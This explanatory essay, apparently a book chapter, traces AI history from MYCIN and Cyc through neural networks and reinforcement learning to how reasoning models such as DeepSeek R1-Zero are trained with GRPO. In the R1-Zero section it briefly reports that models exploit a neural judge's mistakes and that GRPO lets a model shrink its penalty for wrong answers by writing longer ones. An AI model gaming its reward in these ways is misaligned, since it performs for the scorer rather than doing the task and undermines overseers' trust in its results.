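MYCIN's performance is weaker evidence that its builders understood how specialists think. The team had assumed that rules good enough for treating patients would also be good enough for teaching students, but they were not. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same book, explains that a rule might go straight from a finding to a conclusion and leave out the causes and definitions that connect them. Students found such rules hard to understand and remember. MYCIN could reason at the level of a specialist without those connections,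 so its builders needed to record which conclusions specialists draw from which findings, but did not need a full account of how specialists reach them.

### Why the rules became hard to extend

The team had hoped that specialists could add rules one at a time, without looking at the others. In practice, specialists often needed to see similar rules before they could decide how strong a new one should be, and they sometimes had to understand how the program would use it. The team had no method for reconciling specialists who thought about the subject in different terms, and put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. It also wrote software to let specialists enter rules without an engineer, but they still needed one. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls getting knowledge into the program "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems".

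Commercial systems had the same trouble on a larger scale. The computer manufacturer DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

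Expert systems also failed abruptly outside the situations their builders had planned for. John McCarthy, who had co-proposed the Dartmouth project, called them "brittle" for this reason. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die from the diarrhoea long before that. MYCIN had no representation of death, or even of illness. It also accepted the information, entered by McCarthy, that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient.

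A doctor would have noticed both problems, but no specialist had thought to state, in the form these cases required, that patients can die or that men do not get pregnant. The team did add a rule that male patients are not pregnant, mainly to stop MYCIN asking foolish questions, but the rule did not cover the fluid. MYCIN never went into use on hospital wards, partly because doctors disliked typing answers to dozens of questions and would rather have phoned a colleague.

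Douglas Lenat thought that the cure for brittleness was to write down common sense as well. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter a vast body of everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that this would also relieve the bottleneck, because people learn new things by comparing them with what they already know. If Cyc's knowledge included the analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, for instance, the program could suggest a medical counterpart for a military tactic, and a person would not have to write the new rule from scratch. Lenat expected that with enough knowledge the program would begin to learn by reading.

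Cyc never reached that point. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project accumulated about 30 million statements over forty years, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, concluded that there was still no evidence of general intelligence, though the company's secrecy made it hard to judge. One failed project cannot prove that common sense is impossible to write down. But Lenat had more money and patience than anyone else who tried, and language models have since learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it as rules.

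### Knowing more than we can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, we can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. He had earlier discussed cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not know this rule, and Polanyi thought that learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

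Polanyi's observation explains why interviewing specialists gave engineers only part of what they needed. The bicycle example also shows that someone else may be able to work out what a skilled person knows but cannot state. A physicist can work out the rule a cyclist follows, and an engineer could put it into a robot. So tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle to building machines from what scientists can discover than to building them from what people say.

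The economist David Autor used Polanyi's observation to predict which work computers would take over. In 2003, he, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. In a 2014 paper, Autor called the difficulty of automating other tasks "Polanyi's paradox". He expected computers to have difficulty with professional and managerial work that depends on judgement, creativity or persuasion, and also with manual work such as cleaning and serving food, which requires people to recognise objects and adapt to their surroundings.

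That fitted the labour market of the previous few decades, in which clerical and production jobs had declined relative to both groups. But it depended on programmers having to write the rules. Autor recognised in 2014 that machine learning might remove that requirement, because a program could learn from examples what nobody could put into words. He was cautious about how far this would go, and reported a concern that such programs would be right on average but miss important exceptions.

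Machine learning went much further. Neural networks learned to recognise faces and objects from labelled pictures, and language models learned to write persuasive prose. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom got suggestions from a language model trained on the company's past conversations. Agents who used the model resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the gain was about twice as large for less experienced agents. The researchers found signs that the suggestions spread the best agents' habits to others, even though the best agents had never had to explain them.

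So a job is no longer protected from automation just because people can't explain the skill it requires. It matters more whether there are enough examples of good performance or a reliable way to score attempts. Autor's prediction has held up better for physical work in unpredictable places, where examples are expensive to collect, but that isn't the reason he first gave.

The history of expert systems also explains why it once seemed obvious that human reasoning had to be understood before machines could be built to reason. Wang could work from logic, but no comparable theory covered tasks such as choosing drugs for a patient or holding a conversation, so programmers writing rules for them by hand had little to go on except what people know. The claim was a reasonable generalisation from this kind of programming until engineers had another way to program.

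### What neural networks took from the brain

Defenders of the advice to study people can point out that neural networks came from research on the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a simplified nerve cell that is either on or off. It turns on if the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ..., reaches a threshold. If a cell has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, a threshold of 2 gives "and", because both inputs must be on, and a threshold of 1 gives "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these cells could perform logical operations.

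Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey of neuroscience and AI, trace the design of image networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from nerve cells in the visual system of cats around 1960. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others to such an edge anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that the second kind combined signals from the first. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on the two kinds of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

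The design greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. Connecting every point in a picture of 28 by 28 points to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 784², or about 615,000, weights. Sliding one five-by-five pattern detector across the picture takes only 25, because the network uses the same weights everywhere. Engineers took this valuable idea from research on the brain, but the research was on vision in cats, not reasoning. They also trained these networks with gradient descent, passing errors backwards through the layers, which many neuroscientists thought no brain could do.

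A more recent case shows that an analogy with the brain can be misleading about why a model works. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for details, modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. With only 27 million weights, it solved about 40% of a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and it beat some far larger language models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle competition, then tested the parts of the design separately. It found that an ordinary network of similar size did nearly as well as the two modules, and that most of the improvement came from having the model revise its answer repeatedly. Later that year Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung dropped both the biological argument and the two modules,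 and got a higher score with 7 million weights.

### Rewards and animal learning

Reinforcement learning more plausibly rests on a psychological theory. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs began to salivate at a signal they regularly heard before being fed. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from such pairings only to the extent that the outcome surprises them. In a simple version of their theory, V is how strongly the animal expects food, r is the food it gets, and after each trial V becomes V + α(r − V), where α is a learning rate. If r is 1, α is 0.1 and V starts at zero, V rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The steps get smaller because the animal increasingly expects the food.

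Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto extended this rule to expectations that change from moment to moment. The learner compares its present expectation V(s) with the reward plus its next expectation, and adjusts V(s) by α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where s′ is the next situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A game-playing program can therefore learn from a position that turns out better than expected without waiting for the game to end. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that some of the brain's dopamine cells fire in a pattern much like the quantity in square brackets.

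In this case the engineers did use a theory, including its equation. They might have found the method without it, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 had already learned by comparing its evaluations of successive positions. Because the theory was about how animals come to expect rewards, a program that uses it to learn Go still has to discover how to reason about Go. The example supports studying minds to find out how learning works.

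### Soar and language agents

Newell's work has found new use in language agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop where it can store information, use tools and act on the results. A language model by itself has no lasting memory of a task beyond the text in its input, so designers have to decide what an agent should record and when it should retrieve those records.

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and two colleagues proposed modelling language agents on Soar and similar programs. Their framework gives an agent a working memory for the task at hand and long-term memories for events, facts and skills. At each step the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, much as Soar does. The language model generates the proposals, which Newell's group had to write as rules.

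The framework is useful for comparing agents, but Sumers and colleagues applied it mostly to agents that other people had already built. It offers a sensible way to divide up memory and decisions, but leaves out most of what made Soar a theory of human thought. Newell tried to explain how long people take to do tasks and how they improve with practice, and designers of language agents don't need their agents to match people in either respect.

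*Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google, offers a more direct test. The researchers filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character kept a diary of everything it observed, and before acting it retrieved the entries with the highest total score for recency, importance and relevance. The recency score fell by half a per cent for every hour since the character last retrieved the entry. The memory system helped, since human judges found the characters' answers to interview questions less believable when the researchers removed parts of it. But it resembles human memory only loosely, because human forgetting slows down over time and the recency score falls at a constant rate.

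EM-LLM, which Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues presented in 2025, made closer use of psychology and improved measurably. It helps a language model find information in very long texts. It draws on evidence that people divide experience into events at moments of surprise, and that remembering one event tends to bring back others from around the same time. The system measures surprise as −log P, where P is the probability the language model gave to the word that came next. When surprise rises well above its recent average, the system starts a new event. To answer a question, it retrieves the relevant events and some of their neighbours.

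EM-LLM did better than InfLLM, an otherwise similar system that cuts text into blocks of fixed length. An early version of the paper reported an overall gain of 4.3% across a standard set of tasks. The comparison is fair because both systems can run on the same language model, so the gain is probably a real benefit from psychology. However, it is modest, and the theory behind it is about memory rather than reasoning.

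Researchers who build cognitive architectures hope for much more from knowledge of human thinking. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom advise anyone building an artificial mind to start from a model of cognition. In 2017 they described the features on which Soar and its main rivals had converged, including a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and a cycle of about 50 milliseconds in which the mind selects one action at a time. These shared features are a better foundation than any one program. But an architecture specifies only where knowledge goes and how the system uses it. The knowledge itself has to come from elsewhere, and in language agents most of it comes from the trained model.

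### Gigerenzer and the flu

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that AI researchers gave up on human psychology too soon. In *Psychological AI*, he proposes designing algorithms from research on how people make decisions, which he presents as Newell and Simon's original vision. He doesn't expect this to help with stable, well-defined problems such as chess and Go, but proposes it for decisions under uncertainty, where the situation can change unexpectedly. He argues that people handle these situations with simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information.

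His main example is a contest with Google Flu Trends, a service Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches, a week or two before the official figures came out. Its engineers had tested 50 million search terms and kept 45. The service missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came out of season. After Google revised it, it began to overestimate. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness was more than twice the official figure.

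Gigerenzer and three colleagues tried a rule that used only the latest official figure for the share of doctor visits that were flu-related, and predicted that it would not change. This imitates the human tendency to rely on whatever happened most recently. From 2007 to 2015, Google Flu Trends was wrong by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and the simple rule by 0.20.

That striking result is more clearly a success for simplicity than for psychology. Forecasters have long used "no change" as the standard that any elaborate method has to beat, and nobody needs to study people to think of it. David Lazer and colleagues had shown in 2014, using ordinary statistics, that official figures several weeks old predicted flu better than Google's service did, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. The following year, Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published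 a method that combined search data with recent official figures, and it made smaller errors than both Google Flu Trends and the no-change rule. Google's service was therefore a weak comparison, but the search data it used had some value. The no-change rule also cannot warn of an outbreak before the official figures start to rise.

Gigerenzer's case rests on more than flu. *Human and Artificial Decision Making* (Katsikopoulos, 2024) describes a comparison on 64 classification problems between simple heuristics and decision trees, a standard machine-learning method that sorts cases by a series of questions. One kind of heuristic counts the points in favour, weighting them equally. The other asks a few questions in a fixed order and can stop after any of them. On average, both kinds were only half a percentage point less accurate than the decision trees, and they tended to have the advantage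 on harder problems.

Katsikopoulos attributed this to sparsity. A model that uses few pieces of information has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in its training data. This explanation is statistical, and he noted that other researchers derive equally sparse models by mathematical optimisation. Observing people is one way to find a good simple rule, with the advantage that other people can understand the result.

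However, the rules people use are not always good. Katsikopoulos also described how NATO soldiers at checkpoints in Afghanistan decided whether an approaching car was a threat. In nearly all of 1,053 incidents involving civilians, they seem to have relied on whether the driver appeared to obey instructions. The incidents left 204 people injured or dead. Researchers consulted military experts, added a few questions to the soldiers' rule, and estimated that the new rule would have reduced that number to 78. The data included only seven suicide attacks, so it is hard to tell how many attackers the new rule would miss. The estimated improvement came from changing the soldiers' rule with expert help, which is closer to building an expert system than to copying how people think.

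### Tenenbaum's alternative to scaling

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, made the fullest current case for putting a theory of the mind back at the centre of AI. He criticised language models as "jagged", meaning they do very hard things well and some easy things badly. He wrote that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students but got less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Developers have fixed many such failures in later models, so no single example will last long as evidence. His more durable argument is that children and animals learn quickly from little data because their brains build models of the world from the start, and that a machine designed the same way might need much less data and energy.

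His proposal relies on Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with some idea of how likely each possibility is and revises it as evidence comes in. Researchers write the possibilities as a probabilistic program, a small simulation with chance built in. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, such a program reconstructs the scene, runs it forward several times with slight variations, and counts how often the tower collapses. This method accurately predicts people's judgements without training on examples of towers.

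Tenenbaum's group has combined such programs with language models in what it calls a model synthesis architecture. In one test, people read the results of races between teams and judged how strong each athlete was. Given the same results, the system works as follows:

1. A language model turns each statement into code. "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" becomes a condition that the simulated race has to meet.
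2. The language model describes in ordinary English what might affect the result, such as strength and effort.
3. It turns this description into a small probabilistic program.
4. The program works out which strengths are most likely, given the results.

The researchers then introduced facts that nobody had planned for, such as an athlete who could barely stay awake. The system added the new factor to its program, and its judgements matched people's much more closely than a language model's did when it reasoned in words alone.

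This is good evidence for the likeness version's central idea, that a theory of human thought helps in building a machine that thinks as people do. It is less informative about whether such a theory makes a machine reason better, because the researchers scored the system on its agreement with people, who may be wrong. Tenenbaum called the work preliminary. He thought it was far behind the industry's approach but closer to practical use than most people realised, and he described scaling up language models as a bet worth making for those with enough money.

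His colleagues have had some success on tasks with right answers. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, an MIT group entered a US defence research competition to build machines with the common sense of an infant. Its system inferred what simulated characters wanted by working backwards from their actions, and it succeeded on 98% of the tasks. But the tasks were very simple by design, and without a score for a system that lacked the psychological theory, we can't tell how much the theory contributed.

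Tenenbaum acknowledged that in every area where his field's models predict human reasoning well, scientists had written at least part of the code by hand. MYCIN's builders likewise had to write its medical rules by hand. Tenenbaum's group now uses a language model to write the code, so even this approach relies on a system that engineers trained without a theory of human reasoning.

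## How can a model learn to reason when nobody has specified how?

The language models that now write code for Tenenbaum's group learned to reason during training, mostly in two stages. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the base model then tries to solve problems, and the engineers reward the attempts that succeed. The engineers don't have to describe how to solve a problem at either stage.

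### Predicting text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann (2026), *Understanding Large Language Models*, the example is "unhappiness", which one common system splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the error that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over every position in the text. Suppose the text is "A crate holds 12 bottles, so 7 crates hold 84 bottles." If the model gave "84" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If it gave 0.9, the token adds only 0.1. Gradient descent changes the weights a little so that "84" would have been more probable.

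A network could reduce its loss on a sentence by memorising it, but this stops working when there are too many cases to memorise. There are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another, and most of these multiplications appear rarely or never in any collection of text. A network that can multiply will predict all of them, so training favours weights that multiply, although nobody has told the network to multiply or shown it how. The same is true of worked solutions in general. A network can predict the next line of a proof more easily if it can compute what follows from the previous lines. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) borrows the words "whatever it takes" from a social media post to describe what a model does to predict the next token.

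Training can also teach a network shortcuts, because the loss measures how good its predictions are, regardless of how it arrived at them. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a network that has learned only this can already rule out most wrong answers and reduce its loss.

Few people expected this training to produce reasoning, and the philosopher Daniel Rothschild described the results as a shock to people inside and outside AI. In *Language and Thought* (2025), he wrote that one might have expected such a system to pick up some grammar and stay roughly on topic, but not to make up jokes or work through complex problems. He also argued against the suspicion that models only repeat what they have read. To copy an answer, a model would need training text that contained the question and answer together in one passage, and there is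 not enough text in the world for that to explain how models answer so many new questions.

The surprise is evidence that the engineers did not design the training from a theory of reasoning, because such a theory should have let them predict which kinds of reasoning it would produce. Keller and Eisenmann note that researchers still cannot predict many of a model's abilities from its design, training text and loss, even though they know all three exactly.

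### Reasoning in writing

Early language models were much better at questions they could answer in one step than at problems that needed several. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to give the answer to 17 × 24 immediately, it must do the whole calculation within that limit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers it has already written. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

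In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models would write out their steps if the user's request included a few worked examples. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase doesn't specify the steps, so the model relied on what it had learned about them from its training text.

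Engineers then trained models on large numbers of worked solutions, using the same loss as in pretraining. This helped, but people are slow and expensive at writing solutions. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek suspected that human solutions were also poor examples to imitate. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, and leave out the false starts and the checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, argued that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples, and might never find ways of reasoning that people do not use.

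### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning removes the need for worked solutions on problems where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek's researchers developed a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write several attempts. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
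2. Check the final answer of each attempt. Give it a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group.
4. Use gradient descent to make every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in those with a negative advantage less probable.
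5. Go on to other problems with the updated model.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give different advantages:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
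|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A success therefore has a large effect when most attempts at the problem fail, and little effect when most succeed. When all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

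Training reinforces every token in a correct attempt equally, including those in pointless or mistaken steps. Over many thousands of problems, helpful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so they become more likely. Friedberg's program-writing machine failed with a similar rule, but it rated each instruction without regard to the others around it. A language model, by contrast, starts with a fair chance of solving many problems, and the probability of each step depends on all the steps before it.

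Engineers supply problems, correct answers and a program that compares the model's answers with the correct ones. They usually also tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, but nothing in the procedure specifies how it should reason.

### DeepSeek's R1-Zero

The best-documented test of this method is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek announced in January 2025. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped the usual step of training on worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and included about 26,000 mathematics questions ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. The researchers left out questions that ask for a proof because they could not reliably check proofs automatically.

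Training lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The model was rewarded for right answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The researchers chose not to use a second neural network to judge the quality of the reasoning, because they had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

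They followed its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 questions across two papers for strong high school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6%, or about five questions, to 77.9%, or about 23. When the researchers gave it 16 attempts at each question and took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both results were well above the average for human competitors. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the base model scored low at the start even though it might have seen the 2024 questions in training.

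The model's responses also grew steadily longer during training, until it was writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. It increasingly checked its work, looked for other approaches and went back over earlier steps. At one stage, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it did this. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, it broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the beginning. The researchers had not asked for any of this, and the reward depended only on the answer and its format.

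The growing length of the answers is weaker evidence of more thorough reasoning than it seems. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how standard GRPO penalises a long wrong answer less than a short one, so a model can reduce the penalty for being wrong by writing more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a corrected version of the method that uses tokens more efficiently. But this bias can't explain the rise in the score, because padding an answer doesn't make it correct.

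R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. For R1, the version it released as a product, DeepSeek first trained the base model on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. People and another model had rewritten these from R1-Zero's successful solutions. DeepSeek warned that R1's lively, humanlike way of thinking came mainly from this engineering. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell to 59.0% after this stage, which the researchers attributed to the small number of examples, and recovered to 79.8% only after more training. R1-Zero is therefore much better evidence than R1 of what a model can learn from rewards alone.

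Other developers soon adopted the method. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) calls reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers the dominant way to turn a base model into a reasoning model, with GRPO as the standard algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) attributes the resulting ways of reasoning to the training rather than to anything programmers wrote.

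Other systems have gone well beyond R1-Zero's results. Researchers have extended the training to proofs by having models write them in a formal language that a computer can check. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way, reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind helped its gold-medal model by also giving it a collection of good solutions and some general tips on how to approach olympiad problems. The tips are the kind of advice a coach might give, and fall far short of a theory of how people find proofs.

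### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero had no human solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already been trained on an enormous number of them, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges in an appendix. The pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and computer code, so the base model could already produce plausible step-by-step solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not set out to include them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that the base model sometimes stopped to reconsider its work even before reinforcement learning, so the "aha moment" did not originate there.

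The most serious objection to treating R1-Zero as a machine that taught itself to reason is that reinforcement learning may only have brought out habits the model had picked up from people. If so, the model still depends on human reasoning.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much those habits matter. They used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

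The researchers then looked for four habits in what the models wrote:

- checking a result, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high"
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that is not working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. As Qwen improved during training, it also checked and backtracked more, while Llama still rarely did either.

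That could have been a coincidence, since the two models differ in many ways. So the researchers gave Llama examples of Countdown solutions that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so it had learned a way of working from them. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the examples with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so writing more did not help by itself.

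The researchers also tried to teach Llama the habits with more general text. They examined 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They selected pages that showed the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. A version trained on similar pages without the habits improved little.

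Two of the four habits are heuristics from Newell and Simon's programs. The Logic Theorist worked backwards, and the General Problem Solver used subgoals. Gandhi and colleagues cite Simon and Newell's 1971 article when they describe how people search for solutions. Knowing how people solve problems helped them work out why one model improved and another didn't, and decide what to add. This is some of the better evidence for the strategy version of the prerequisite claim, the advice to study people.

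The finding gives less support to the idea that builders must know about these habits. Qwen had them before Gandhi and colleagues looked for them. Alibaba has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers encouraged the habits deliberately, but no one had to write a rule for when to backtrack. If the result holds beyond two small models and one game, a reasoner may need certain habits whether or not its builder knows what they are. Newell and Simon's hypothesis about symbol systems likewise concerns what the reasoner must have.

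When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning led it to check and backtrack more, and to set subgoals and work backwards less. The last two are the habits most closely associated with Newell and Simon. The shift probably reflects the game. A Countdown problem has few numbers, so trying combinations and checking them works well. Gandhi and colleagues expected other tasks to favour other habits. Nobody had to predict which habits would suit Countdown, because training reinforced the ones that earned rewards.

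### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

During 2025 researchers argued over whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already had. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, the model will usually fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128.

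*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the models more likely to use good solutions they could already produce, but had also made them lose some rarer ones.

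With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, reported that much longer reinforcement learning led models to strategies that the base model could not find even after very many attempts. However, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reported that the gains shrank after thousands of training steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

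The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody knew exactly what the base models had been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty, and counted a solution as right only if both its steps and its answer were right.

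On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved the models' first attempts but not their chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found. But when the researchers trained the models on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, with 11 to 14 operations, the models solved problems they had been unable to solve even in 128 attempts. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems much too hard for the models helped little.

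A model can solve new problems without learning any new kind of step, by becoming more reliable at the steps it already knows. Suppose it gets each step of a 15-step problem right 60% of the time. It will get all 15 right about once in 2,000 attempts, so in 128 attempts it has a 6% chance of solving the problem at least once. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the problem on about one attempt in five. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how we define an ability.

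The model does need some pretraining on relevant problems. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a second type of story appeared in pretraining, using only its simplest problems. Later reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve harder problems of that type when the simple ones made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

Later studies have mostly found the same mixture. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented an arithmetic with eleven arbitrary symbols so that models could not rely on text from their earlier training. They taught models to work forwards from the starting value, backwards from the result, or both ways. Working forwards suits problems where the result is unknown, and working backwards suits the rest. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models taught only one method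 levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Those taught both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method to use for which problem. Training also made the methods more reliable, but the researchers saw no new ones emerge.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model, before this training, solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly taught the model to lay out its answers properly, and longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

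The advantage formula explains why it is hard to train a model beyond what it can already do. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new idea. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way to overcome this limit. In each of three rounds, they identified problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

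The evidence so far therefore suggests that reinforcement learning mainly selects and strengthens abilities the base model already has, and extends them when the problems are just hard enough. But most of these experiments used small models and short training runs. The leading companies train much larger models for longer and publish few details, so the same limits may not apply to their models.

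This dispute matters less for the prerequisite claim than for how far such models can go beyond the reasoning in their training text. Whether reinforcement learning creates the ability to reason or only brings out an ability the model gained by predicting text, nobody specified how to reason.

The results qualify DeepSeek's suspicion that human patterns of reasoning hold a model back. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models did best when they had examples of two methods to choose from, and Cai and colleagues' models needed a few worked solutions to solve harder problems. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), developers now commonly combine training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning. Someone who recognises good reasoning can therefore speed up a model's learning by choosing good examples.

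### Training without human-written problems

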